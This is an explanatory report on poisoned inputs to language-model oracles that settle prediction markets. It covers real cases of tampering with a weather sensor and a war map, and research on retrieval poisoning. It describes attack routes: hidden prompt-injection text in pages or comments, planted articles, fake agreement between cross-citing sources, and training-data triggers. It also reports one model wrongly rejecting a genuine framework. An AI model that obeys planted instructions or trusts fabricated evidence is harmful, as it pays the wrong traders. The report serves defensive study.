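# Poisoned inputs to AI oracles in prediction markets, and defences that use several models

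## How prediction markets are settled, and where language models come in

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The contracts cover elections, court rulings, football matches and even the price of bitcoin an hour from now. The decision about whether the event happened is called the resolution, and the person, vote or program that supplies it is called the oracle. In an AI oracle, a language model reads web pages or data feeds and makes that decision. Several firms have built or tested AI oracles since 2024. Their weak point is that anyone who can change what the model reads may be able to change who gets paid. Material altered or planted for that purpose is called a poisoned input. One proposed defence is to put the same question to several models and combine their answers.

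### What a contract pays, and on what

A contract that pays $1 if the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raises interest rates before March might trade at 40 cents. A trader who buys 1,000 of them for $400 collects $1,000 if the contract resolves Yes, a profit of $600, and loses her $400 if it resolves No. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if the Fed does not raise rates by then, costs about 60 cents, and its holders gain when she loses.

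Traders commonly read the 40 cents as a 40% chance. Kota (2026) gives the usual reason in a Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. People have an incentive to buy if they think the chance is higher than the price and to sell if they think it is lower, and their trades move the price towards the traders' collective estimate.

Contracts pay out according to the oracle's verdict, even if it is wrong. Suppose the Fed raises rates and the oracle returns No. The trader who correctly bet on a rise loses her $400, and those who bet against it collect $1 per contract. For a holder of 1,000 contracts, the verdict makes a difference of $1,000, whatever she paid for them. Traders who expect an error will also trade on it, so in a contract's last days the price tracks the expected verdict, which usually but not always matches the expected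 truth. Kota puts the 2025 trading volume of Polymarket, a blockchain-based market, at over $33 billion.

A resolution can go wrong, or at least anger traders, without anyone cheating. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal report from May 2026, describes a trader who bet $567 on Polymarket against a cease-fire between Israel and Hezbollah. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders disagreed more about whether the contract's rules counted it as a cease-fire than about what had happened in Lebanon. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* distinguishes three kinds of failure: ambiguous wording, as in this dispute; misreporting by token holders who have large positions and profit from it; and a data source that has failed or been manipulated. Poisoned inputs are a form of data source manipulation.

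### Staff, price feeds and bonded proposals

Kalshi, an American exchange supervised by the federal derivatives regulator, has its own employees settle its contracts. According to Kota, an operations team checks the outcome against authoritative sources named in advance, such as government statistics or league results, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. Traders therefore have to trust a single company, but they know which one it is. Polymarket's separate American platform works in much the same way, with a Markets Team deciding whether the criteria have been met, according to PolymarketGuide's *Oracles*, which is hosted apart from Polymarket's own site.

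A program can settle a market when the answer is a number. But a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money) cannot look anything up, because every computer on the network must reach the same result and a web request may return different results at different times. Chainlink uses a network of independent operators, called nodes, to bring outside data onto the blockchain. Chainlink's *The Mechanics of a Prediction Market Oracle* describes how the oracle queries several independent data providers, combines their figures into one answer and delivers it to the smart contract, which pays the winners.

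Polymarket uses such a feed for its "up-down" markets, for instance on whether bitcoin will rise over a given hour. According to Polymarket's documentation, the feed supplies a time-weighted average price at the start of the hour and another at the end. If the second equals or exceeds the first, the market resolves Up; otherwise it resolves Down. No one has to interpret anything, and Polymarket provides no dispute procedure for these markets. This method can't settle markets on events such as cease-fires.

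For nearly everything else, the international platform relies on UMA, a protocol whose "optimistic" oracle treats an answer as true unless somebody objects. According to Polymarket, the process usually starts when a proposer submits an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects during the two-hour challenge period that follows, the market resolves and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond. To object, a challenger must post a bond of equal size.

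The first objection opens a second round with a new proposal, and only if someone disputes that one too does the question go to the holders of UMA's tokens. They debate for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 more, so a disputed market takes four to six days, while an undisputed one takes two hours. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the code that links UMA to Polymarket's newest contracts, adds that the first disputed proposal still goes to a vote eventually, but the market ignores the result and follows the second round. Gensyn calls the proposing part of this process the report layer and the challenging part the dispute layer.

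Since August 2025, only approved addresses have been able to propose how a Polymarket market resolves, although the documentation still says anyone can. The Block reported the change in *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Risk Labs, the foundation behind UMA, drew up the initial list of 37 addresses, which included its own employees, Polymarket's employees, and users with more than 20 past proposals and an accuracy above 95%. Anyone can still dispute a proposal.

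Most contracts are settled without a dispute. In June 2025 UMA (2025) reported that 98.2% of proposals passed undisputed, and attributed more than 80% of the disputes to proposals made too early. A Polymarket spokeswoman told the Journal, in a story carried by Mint, that 0.2% of contracts reach a token vote. The vote has its own problems, since voters may hold stakes in the contracts they judge. But the ordinary Polymarket contract pays out on one proposer's answer if nobody contests it within two hours, so its protection depends on someone watching who is able to put up $750 to dispute a wrong answer.

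### The steps of an AI oracle

Language models appeal to oracle designers because they might fill the gap between price feeds, which cannot interpret the text of a truce, and staff and voters, who are slow and expensive. A model can compare rules written in ordinary English with many news reports and return an answer in seconds. Kota stresses that this is a different task from forecasting. The event lies in the past, so the work resembles fact-checking, and the model has to judge whether the available evidence shows that the stated conditions were met.

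a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* adds an argument from neutrality. The model holds no tokens, has no stake in the outcome and cannot take a bribe, and traders can inspect the whole mechanism before they place a bet. (The investment firm has money in Gensyn, which runs a market of this kind.) The argument is sound as far as the model goes. It does not cover the documents in front of the model, and Gensyn's *Building Delphi* concedes as much when it calls trustworthiness "a property of the model plus what you feed it."

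What one feeds it, and when, is clearest from the whole sequence, with the interest-rate contract as the example.

1. Contract wording. The rules fix the question, the end date, the treatment of edge cases and usually a resolution source, meaning the page, feed or publication that decides the outcome. For the rate contract that might be the Fed's own announcement. Everything downstream depends on this text, because the model judges the evidence against it.

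2. Search query. A program turns the wording into something a search engine can use. Kota's system simply put the question into a template that begins "What is the result of this question". The designers of a test for Chainlink, Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, had a model rewrite the question first, with explicit dates, because models tend to lose track of when a page was written relative to the event.

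3. Retrieval. A search service returns documents. Kota's system took up to ten, and a date filter excluded anything published later than one day after the market's resolution date. The Chainlink system used Perplexity or Google's Gemini to find pages and then collected their complete text, where a cheaper design would have made do with the excerpts.

4. Evidence packet. The program bundles the retrieved material for the model. In Kota's version the packet holds the question, the time of retrieval, the query, and for each source a title, a web address, a publication date and some extracted highlights. Apart from whatever its training left behind, the model has no other view of the world.

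5. Verdict with confidence. The model returns an outcome, a statement of how sure it is, and its reasoning. A hackathon prototype in Chainlink's gallery of projects shows the form: Yes, No or Invalid, with a confidence on a scale from 0 to 10,000 and a short justification. The confidence is text that the model generates like the rest of its answer, and nothing guarantees that a stated 90% is right nine times in ten.

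6. Payment. Ordinary code compares the verdict with a rule and moves the money. In the prototype all the nodes must first arrive at an identical result. At 80% confidence or more the winners share the pool, and below that everyone gets a refund.

Real systems vary these steps. Some search twice, some query a data service directly instead of searching the web, and some put a human or a waiting period between the verdict and the payment. Outsiders can influence a web search in a way they can't influence the payment code. Anyone can publish a page about the Federal Reserve, and if the search service ranks it high enough, it goes into the packet.

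### How accurate the early systems were

Vass and his colleagues tested their system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets that each had more than $100,000 in trading volume. They counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched Polymarket's recorded resolution. They report accuracy of 89.3% overall, with 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. Overall, the system gave roughly 178 wrong answers.

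Results differed between subjects because some outcomes are better reported than others. A football match ends at a known time, and dozens of outlets repeat the official score. The system did badly when it had to count things over a period or put them in order. The test asked, for example, whether Elon Musk posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, and whether a rate rise came before or after a GDP report. News articles seldom contain that kind of tally, because few readers want one. The model therefore had the most room for error on the questions with the thinnest public record, even with nobody trying to mislead it.

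UMA's record goes back further, to around the middle of 2024, when an outside contributor built an agent that ran on a local machine and scraped the web for answers to Polymarket questions. This first attempt failed. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) puts the agent's accuracy at about 60% and names data retrieval as the biggest obstacle. UMA started its successor, the Optimistic Truth Bot, in March 2025. The bot's first version made a single call to Perplexity, a search service built on language models, and let through too many invented answers. UMA then divided the work among three components, which it described in some detail that July (UMA, 2025).

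A router classifies each question as price, sports or general and picks a solver. For price and sports questions, the solver writes a short Python script that fetches the number directly from the Binance exchange or a sports-data service. General questions go to the Perplexity solver, which is instructed to cite a source for every claim. A filter then deletes any sentence that lacks a web address, but having an address doesn't show that the page is trustworthy. When the classification is uncertain, the router uses both solvers. An overseer checks the format and plausibility of the result, partly by comparing it with the market price, and can send the question back with a hint about what went wrong.

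The bot can answer Yes, No, 50-50 or Too Early. The last option matters because many of UMA's disputes concern premature proposals. If the overseer finds that the evidence does not exist yet, or if four attempts fail, the bot marks the market Too Early, waits five minutes and tries again.

Later accounts disagree about how accurate it was. Kota gives approximately 90% and others give 78%, but both figures come from UMA's post of June 2025. The summary at the top of the post gives "upwards of 90% accuracy", while the body gives an overall figure of about 78% across all market types, after more than 3,000 markets. Accuracy rises to 95% when UMA leaves out the 50-50 and Too Early cases, and it is 99.3% on sports and asset prices. On "mention markets", where traders bet on how often a politician will say a particular word, it is 72% even without the Too Early cases.

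How worrying the gap between 78% and 95% is depends on what the discarded cases were. UMA attributes the gap to caution, because the bot holds back when it cannot defend an answer. A needless Too Early delays settlement but doesn't send money to the wrong people. But the post also defines the 95% by how the markets themselves resolved. Under that definition, some of the discarded errors could be premature Yes or No answers to questions that were still open, which can pay the wrong people. The 78% is probably the better guide to how the bot would perform if someone simply switched it on, while the 95% better reflects how it handles settled questions.

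UMA's comparison with human performance also needs care, because it sets the bot's accuracy against the 98.2% of proposals that drew no dispute, and an undisputed proposal is not necessarily correct. The bot's 78% is not directly comparable with Chainlink's 89.3% either. Chainlink tested heavily traded markets whose outcomes were already on record, so it was hardly ever too early to tell. The truth bot worked on live questions, but its task was made easier because it ran only after a human had made a proposal, which is a fair sign that evidence exists.

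Both tests measured honest error. The verdicts moved no money, so nobody had a reason to plant anything where these systems would find it.

### Where a model's verdict pays out in 2026

The clearest case is Delphi, from Gensyn, a company that builds infrastructure for decentralised AI. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reported the launch in April. At first, only invited users could create markets, but anyone could trade. Gensyn has since moved Delphi to its main network. The company prefers the term "information markets". The verdict still determines who gets paid, but unlike in the dollar contract above, winners share a pool, so their return depends on how much money is on each side.

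The creator of a Delphi market chooses the judging model in advance. According to The Block, Gensyn's chief executive says that the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are fixed from then on. The creator also writes the settlement prompt, starting from a template for the subject. Gensyn reports that in its trial phase, a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement. Creators can choose quick settlement by commercial models or slower settlement by an open model, which runs in an environment that produces a receipt so that anyone can repeat the run and compare the answer.

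That receipt addresses the worry that the operator tampered with the model or its output, but it can't show whether the model's sources were genuine. A model that read a forged press release will read it the same way on the second run, so the receipt will still match. *Building Delphi* explains what someone who doubts a result can inspect, but it describes no way for them to reverse a payout. Even if the model has no stake in the outcome, the market creator who wrote its instructions does, because the creator puts up the initial liquidity and keeps a position in the market.

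UMA took the opposite approach with its truth bot, which as of July 2025 posted recommendations on X and submitted nothing to the oracle. UMA describes the plan as "AI proposes and humans decide", and expects the bot to eventually make proposals itself, which would still be open to challenge. But a model's answer would then stand whenever nobody objected within the window, which is nearly always the case by UMA's own figures. Polymarket has also put commentary from Perplexity and xAI's Grok on its market pages to help traders, but this commentary isn't used to settle markets.

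Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to let a language model decide how its markets settle. Kota and the Journal both wrote in May 2026 that Kalshi settles its markets in house. Polymarket is partway through replacing its contracts. On 5 October 2026 its protocol lead, Rajath Alex, announced that the first live trial markets were running on the new version, and that new markets would tentatively switch to it on 2 November. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) describes a new component, the OracleAggregator, which can take resolutions from UMA, Chainlink and "other data sources", but names no AI oracle among them. In OpenZeppelin's July audit of the UMA side of the new system, resolution still follows the order of bonded proposal, challenge window and token vote. The method for ordinary markets therefore looks unchanged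 for now, although the OracleAggregator would presumably make it easier to add a model later because it is built to accept further sources.

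## What counts as a poisoned input

A poisoned input is material that someone has altered or planted to make an AI oracle reach a verdict that the evidence would not support, or would not support yet, if everyone had left it alone. It can be a number from a weather station, a news article, a line of hidden text, or a document in the model's training data. An accurate report of the Fed's decision is not a poisoned input, even if the trader who publishes it hopes it will help her win.

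A forged press release is a poisoned input even if the model correctly ignores it. The material doesn't have to be false either, since an instruction to answer Yes makes no factual claim. An insider's edit counts as much as a hacker's. An honest mistake never counts, but a careless clerk and a forger can give the model exactly the same words, so the evidence packet often won't show whether an error was deliberate. Investigators have to look for the motive elsewhere, such as in trading records.

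The definition excludes attacks that change the event itself. Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026) recalls a warning from American senators that bets on the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 might tempt people into arson. If someone set a fire to win such a bet, reports of the fire would be accurate, and an oracle that relied on them would be right. The definition also excludes a trader who moves the price of bitcoin by buying it in the last seconds of an hourly contract, because the price change is real. Slanted contract wording is also a separate problem, since traders can read the wording before they bet.

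### Where the material gets in

The routes differ in who can use them, how early the attacker has to act and what evidence remains. The times below are estimates based on how these systems work, because nobody has measured them.

| Point of entry | Who can do it | How long before settlement | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument or official page | Anyone who can reach the instrument; the publisher's staff; a hacker with their passwords | Minutes to hours, while the reading or page still counts | Marks on equipment, edit logs, archived copies, readings from other instruments |
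| Planted article | Anyone who can publish online | Hours to weeks, so that a search service can find and rank it | The page, unless its author deletes it; the age of the site |
| Hidden instruction | Anyone who can add text to a page that the system retrieves | Up to the moment of retrieval, if the system fetches pages live | The instruction itself, if someone kept the packet |
| Database or tool | Staff of a data service, maintainers of the oracle's software, or intruders | Possibly weeks, if the change lies dormant until the oracle's query | Server logs and altered code, which outsiders rarely see |
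| Training data | Anyone whose text enters the training set; suppliers of data for later fine-tuning | Probably months, before the developer fixes the model's weights | Almost none in the packet; perhaps a pattern of odd verdicts |

Tampering with an instrument or an official page is hard, but it is powerful if the contract names that page as its resolution source. The oracle has been instructed to trust the page, the false figure appears at the right address and under the right name, and the attacker has no rival sources to outweigh.

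To get a planted article past a search like the one in Kota's system, a forger would need it to rank in the top ten and carry an acceptable date. That is difficult for a Fed decision, because every financial outlet reports it. It should be much easier for a question about how often a celebrity posted about a cryptocurrency in March, because there may be no other article on the subject. Such counting questions were also the ones Chainlink's test system did badly on, even though nobody was attacking it.

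A hidden instruction is a form of prompt injection, in which a document contains text that the model treats as an instruction instead of as evidence. The attacker might put it in white text on a white background, in the page's source code, or in a reader's comment under a genuine article. Posting a comment requires neither control over the site nor a forged story. A system that collects the complete text of each page, as Chainlink's did, is more likely to pick up the instruction than one that uses short extracts, although an extract can contain it too. Unlike a wrong date or number, a hidden instruction is good evidence of intent, because people rarely write instructions to a language model about settling a bet by accident.

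Some oracles, such as UMA's truth bot when it looks up prices and sports scores, query a service directly and may never open a web page. Someone who controlled that service, or software that the oracle's script depends on, could return a false figure to the oracle and the true one to everybody else. A trader who later checked the public website would find nothing wrong.

Training-data poisoning is the least direct route. Months before an event, an attacker can't know the result, so she would have to plant a general behaviour, such as treating a certain website as reliable or answering Yes whenever a certain phrase appears, and later get that website or phrase into the packet. On Delphi, the model would have to have this behaviour already when the market's creator chooses it. The receipt wouldn't expose the poisoning, because rerunning the same model would reproduce the behaviour.

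The next section covers experiments on how often models are fooled by such inputs. The real cases below show what people will do to a settlement source, or to the person behind it, when money depends on it. None of them involved an AI oracle, but we can use them to test the definition by imagining a model reading the same material.

### The temperature sensor in Paris

Polymarket runs daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris, and until 19 April 2026 it took the figure from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. In the early evening of 6 April, the temperature recorded there rose by about 4°C in 12 minutes, to 22.5°C, and then returned to normal. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, gives these readings and takes much of its story from the French broadcaster BFMTV. On 15 April, the recorded temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and started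 to fall when it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C, again in 12 minutes. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg story, takes these figures from the station's own data and quotes the meteorologist Ruben Hallali on an abrupt drop in humidity at about the same time.

CNN's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) puts traders' winnings at $14,000 on the first evening and $20,000 on the second, and describes the second bet as one on 22°C. Bloomberg, using the market's own data, reports that one trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature. Either bet would pay out on a reading of 22°C, but Bloomberg's version fits better with what the blockchain analysts Bubblemaps found. According to Ta Nea, they identified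 a trader who bought "No" shares shortly before the second spike and made 180 times the stake. A share that pays $1 must have cost about half a cent to return that much. The afternoon's peak seemed to be over, and traders had all but ruled out a higher one.

Almost anyone could have reached the sensor. Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026), citing a visit to the site by Le Monde, describes a one-metre barrier beside a public road, with no camera covering the area. A small pink padlock appeared on the instrument shelter after the suspicions arose. Weather enthusiasts and gamblers have suggested that the tool was a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, according to NPR (2026).

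The evidence for tampering is strong but circumstantial. No neighbouring station recorded a similar change. Heating air lowers its relative humidity, so the drop that Hallali noticed is consistent with a hairdryer. A gust of warm, dry air could also explain the drop, but it should have left some sign at other stations. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the equipment and told DL News that it based its complaint to the airport police partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". It has not said publicly what those findings were. In the public record, only the timing connects whoever heated the sensor, if someone did, with whoever held the contracts.

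The complaint led to a criminal investigation, which the cybercrime unit of the Paris public prosecutor's office opened on 4 May and gave to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the national gambling regulator. ANJ mentioned the affair when it announced that it had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website on 16 July. Polymarket said on 21 August that it was contesting the block in the French courts. Boursorama's report on the challenge still called the manipulation "presumed" and mentioned no arrest. In France, interfering with an automated data system carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

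If the inquiry confirms the suspicion, this is poisoning through an instrument, because traders use the station's reading as a measure of the weather in Paris and someone would have altered it so that it no longer measured that. Read literally, the contract still paid out correctly, since it asked for the highest temperature the station recorded, which was 22°C. Polymarket did not reverse the payout. An AI oracle told to follow the rules would also have returned 22°C, and could have done so without any forged documents in its packet.

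The contract settled on the day's maximum temperature, so a few minutes of false heat were enough to manipulate it. The same spike would have moved the day's average by less than a tenth of a degree.

Kennedy and colleagues report that members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, quickly flagged the first spike to Météo-France. But nine days later, another spike at the same station settled another contract. Polymarket then moved the Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport without a public announcement. The move replaced a compromised instrument, but the contracts still depend on one station.

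### The map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, publishes an interactive map of the front in Ukraine, and Polymarket has used it to settle contracts on whether Russia will take particular towns. One of these contracts, *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21*, counts a certain intersection in the town as captured if ISW's map shows any part of it in red by the deadline, even if Russia later loses control.

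The trouble involved a contract with an earlier deadline, in mid-November 2025. According to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed a Russian advance on the town that had not happened. After the contract resolved, another edit removed the advance. investingLive's *Event markets are begging to be gamed. Here is an example* (2025) puts the amount wagered at $1.3 million.

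ISW (2025) acknowledged an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" in a statement on 17 November, and apologised. It said that the edit had not affected its assessments and was gone before the next day's work began. Responsible Statecraft points out that ISW did not mention gambling in the statement, and attributes the edit to an apparent intervention by an ISW staff member. On the day of the statement, the name of an employee who had worked on the map disappeared from ISW's website. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, cites sources who said that ISW had fired the employee, and adds that ISW would not comment on the reason.

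The accounts disagree about when the edit appeared. ISW dates it to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time. 404 Media reports that the map showed Russia holding the town just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November (5:48 a.m. Eastern), well before that night. The discrepancy matters because the case for a corrupt edit depends heavily on the order of events. Both accounts agree that a false advance appeared on the map and then disappeared.

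The edit to ISW's map was probably poisoning, but the motive is less certain than in Paris. ISW has admitted that somebody changed the map without permission, while the police in Paris still have to prove that somebody tampered with the thermometer. But a map editor might publish a draft by mistake or act too soon on an unconfirmed report, whereas it is hard to think of an innocent reason to warm an airport thermometer. Showing that the edit was made to influence the contract would require evidence that the editor held a position, or took money or instructions from someone who did, and no such evidence is public.

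Under the rules, a brief change to the map could again decide the outcome. An AI oracle that checked the map while the intersection was red would have had good grounds to answer Yes. A second check the next day would have shown that the red was gone. A trader who had bet on Yes could still have cited the clause about later loss of control, although that clause concerns the Russian army, not corrections to a map.

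Some gamblers have approached ISW openly. Știrile ProTV's *„Abominabil”*, a Romanian account of a Guardian investigation, describes a trader annoyed by how the map depicted Kostiantynivka, another contested town. Traders had bet more than $500,000 on whether Russia would capture it this year, and the answer depended on whether the map showed the railway station under Russian control. He asked another trader, who had reached the institute before, to try again. The second trader replied that its staff would not listen to anyone, but then decided to phone them.

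A request for a correction is not a poisoned input, even from someone who would profit by it, because ISW's mapmakers can check the claim and refuse. But if one of these traders had sent them a faked video of soldiers at the station, and they had redrawn the map because of it, the new map would have been a poisoned input. It would count even though the mapmakers published it in good faith, because a trader would have caused the change in order to win.

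### Threats to a reporter

In March 2026 gamblers threatened Emanuel Fabian, an Israeli journalist, to make him change his report on a missile strike outside Jerusalem. Their bet on whether Iran would attack Israel on a particular day depended on the report. Știrile ProTV describes the threats without naming him, and The Straits Times mentions an unnamed Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressured him.

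This is coercion, and the definition covers the material obtained, not the threat used to obtain it. If a journalist gave in and rewrote his report, the new version would be a poisoned input of the first kind in the table, because it would be a genuine page that someone had altered to influence a verdict. The same is true of a page changed through a bribe or a stolen password. These methods differ greatly in law and in their effect on the victim, but the model receives the same altered page in each case.

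A coerced article would be especially convincing to an AI oracle because a real reporter would have published it under his own name on an established newspaper's site. The threatening messages, which are the clearest sign of coercion, would be in his inbox and not in the packet. An archived copy of the original article would show that the text had changed, but news stories about missile strikes are often revised for honest reasons.

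Coercion can also start later than planting an article, because the traders don't need to build a site or wait for a search engine to find it. They can wait until the report that matters goes against them, then pressure the one person who can change it before the contract settles. That person is in most danger when a single report decides the outcome. If a dozen newspapers had independently described the same strike, the traders would have much less to gain by threatening one reporter.

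### A late website and a disputed suit

The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 ended when the president signed a funding bill on the evening of 12 November. A contract on the end date relied on a government website that recorded the change a day late. Nobody appears to have tampered with the site, so this was source error, or perhaps only source delay.

Whether the resulting verdict was wrong depends on the contract. If the contract is about when the shutdown ended, the correct answer is the day of the signature. If it is about what the website showed, the late date is correct, and a trader who had noticed how slowly the site was updated could have profited without deceiving anyone. An AI oracle would need to work out which date the contract means, and might also need to detect that news reports and the official page gave different dates.

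If an official with a position in the contract had produced the same page by deliberately entering a false date, that would be poisoning. The oracle would receive the same text in both cases, so a rule for handling conflicting dates could not depend on whether anyone had cheated.

The dispute over Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes arose from ambiguous wording, not from an error in any source. A Polymarket contract asked whether the Ukrainian president would wear a suit before July 2025. In late June he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers. Several news organisations called the outfit a suit, other people said it wasn't one, and after a dispute UMA's token holders settled the contract as No. The photographs were public, and nobody claimed that they were fake. The traders disagreed about what "suit" meant, and the contract didn't define it.

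Many traders suspected the voters of serving their own interests, a complaint also made after UMA's vote on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. If they were right, the fault would lie in the dispute layer and the evidence would have been sound, so the case would not count as a poisoned input.

Ambiguous wording would still help an attacker if a model were the judge. In the Paris contract, an attacker had to make a thermometer give a false reading, and to fake the fall of Myrnohrad someone had to change a map that other people check every day. To influence a verdict on whether Zelensky's jacket was a suit, an attacker could publish a few articles in which tailors argue that it was or wasn't. Each might be a defensible opinion with no factual errors. The articles would count as poisoned inputs if the attacker had planted them to tip the verdict, but that would be very hard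 to prove.

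## How false evidence becomes a wrong verdict

Planted articles about a jacket can change a verdict only if the oracle's search returns them and the model relies on them. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built an attack around these two requirements, and most later experiments measure one or the other. Here, a model "believes" planted text if it bases its answer on that text.

### Getting retrieved and getting believed

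*PoisonedRAG* is about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and gives the best matches to a language model. An AI oracle that searches the web does much the same. In the systems that Zou and colleagues attacked, software turns the question and every document into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then gives the model the k documents whose vectors are closest to the question's, where k is a small fixed number.

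Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer question Q with R, and plants a text P. In the paper's example, Q asks who the chief executive of OpenAI is, and R is Tim Cook. The retrieval condition is that P ranks among the k texts closest to Q. The generation condition is that the model would answer R if P were the only text it was given.

These conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated the question would match it almost perfectly but give the model no answer. Meeting the generation condition doesn't guarantee success, because a real packet contains other documents. A model that accepts a forged report on its own may reject it alongside nine genuine ones. Planting several texts helps the attacker because each one adds support for R and takes a place that a genuine document would have filled.

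In one test in *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues planted five texts per target question among 2,681,468 genuine ones and got the answer they wanted to 97% of the questions. Their simulated attacker could not read the collection, query the model or examine the retriever. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack, CorruptRAG, which uses a single planted text per question and reportedly outperforms earlier methods. The models in *PoisonedRAG*, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, are now old. The attackers in both papers could also add text directly to the collection. That is realistic for a collection built from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, but someone who publishes a page on the open web still has to get a search engine to rank it.

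An attack succeeds with probability r × b, where r is the chance that the planted text reaches the evidence packet and b is the chance that it changes the verdict once there. An attacker with a one-in-five chance of reaching the packet and a one-in-three chance of changing the verdict would succeed about once in 15 attempts. If the attacker controls the page that the contract names as its resolution source, r is close to 1 and the result depends almost entirely on b. Most of the experiments below also fix r at or near 1, either by placing the planted text at the top of the search results or by counting only the runs in which the model saw it. Their success rates therefore estimate b and overstate how often an outsider with a new website would succeed.

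### Tests with web search

A televised consumer investigation met both conditions on the real web in March 2026. Its makers invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and published fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials. Several chatbots then named it among their top choices when users asked for a health bracelet. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* as an example of the kind of attack they set out to measure. Presumably no genuine page contradicted the fakes, because the product didn't exist, and someone forging evidence about an obscure event would have much the same advantage.

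*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each search, the researchers saved ten real Google results, which is also the most that Kota's oracle puts in a packet. They replaced either the first result or the first three with fabricated ones, and counted an attack as a success if the model's final answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

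The attacks' success rate depended heavily on the model, at 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It depended just as much on the type of attack. Averaged over all the models, instructions hidden in a page worked 0.3% of the time, and false facts hidden in the same places worked 2.4% of the time. A single page that claimed institutional authority worked 14.2% of the time, three pages that seemed to agree independently 24.8% (73% on Gemini 3 Flash), and three pages that cited one another 37.2%. Adding more distinct sources raised the rate further, but repeating one source did not.

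It is sensible for a model or a human fact-checker to give more weight to a claim that several outlets report. The attack exploits this by faking agreement between outlets. An oracle whose main protection is reading ten documents is vulnerable because one person can write three of them.

The two most resistant models did less well in an additional test by Chen and colleagues, in which models advised on add-ons for AI agents and a recommendation became a command to install something. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, rejecting OpenClaw, a genuine agent framework, in eight of ten cases with no attack. An oracle that dismissed the only report of a real event would pay the wrong side, as would one that believed a forgery. A score of 0% on product advice is therefore weak evidence about how a model would settle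 contracts.

Bi and colleagues tested ten models, including some newer ones, but the experiment's tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison with the rates above. They added 770 poisoned pages promoting invented brands to a closed collection of 72,039 genuine web pages, and let the models search it over several rounds. The simplest poisoned pages only asserted that the brand was good, while the most elaborate backed the claim with ratings, certificates and test reports. Among runs in which the model had seen a poisoned page, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the fake brand 29.7% of the time with the simplest version and 51.6% with the most elaborate, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 33.3% and 46.8% of the time. These rates probably exaggerate the danger to an oracle, because even calling a product "worth considering" counted as an endorsement, and a model that had to answer Yes or No might have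 said No.

Warning the models about poisoning helped some of them. On the elaborate pages, a cautionary prompt cut the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 51.6% to 33.3%, and for the open model Kimi K3 from 35.9% to 18.8%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 46.8% to 42.9%, and on the simplest pages it did not improve.

Bi and colleagues also recorded how often the models checked the claim against independent pages. Across all ten models, this happened in about 2% of runs without the warning and 17% with it. In 23 of the runs with the warning, a model first accepted the fake brand and then found independent evidence, and it dropped the brand in 17 of them. These figures are more encouraging than the paper's abstract, which says that such checks rarely lead a model to correct itself. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the bigger problem was how seldom the models checked.

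Two other comparisons in the paper are relevant to oracle design. In the first, both models endorsed fewer fake brands when they could search repeatedly than when they had to answer from a single batch of pages. An oracle that assembles one packet of evidence and asks for a verdict is closer to the single-batch setup. In the second, which switched step-by-step reasoning on and off, reasoning without the warning lowered the rate of endorsing fake brands from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

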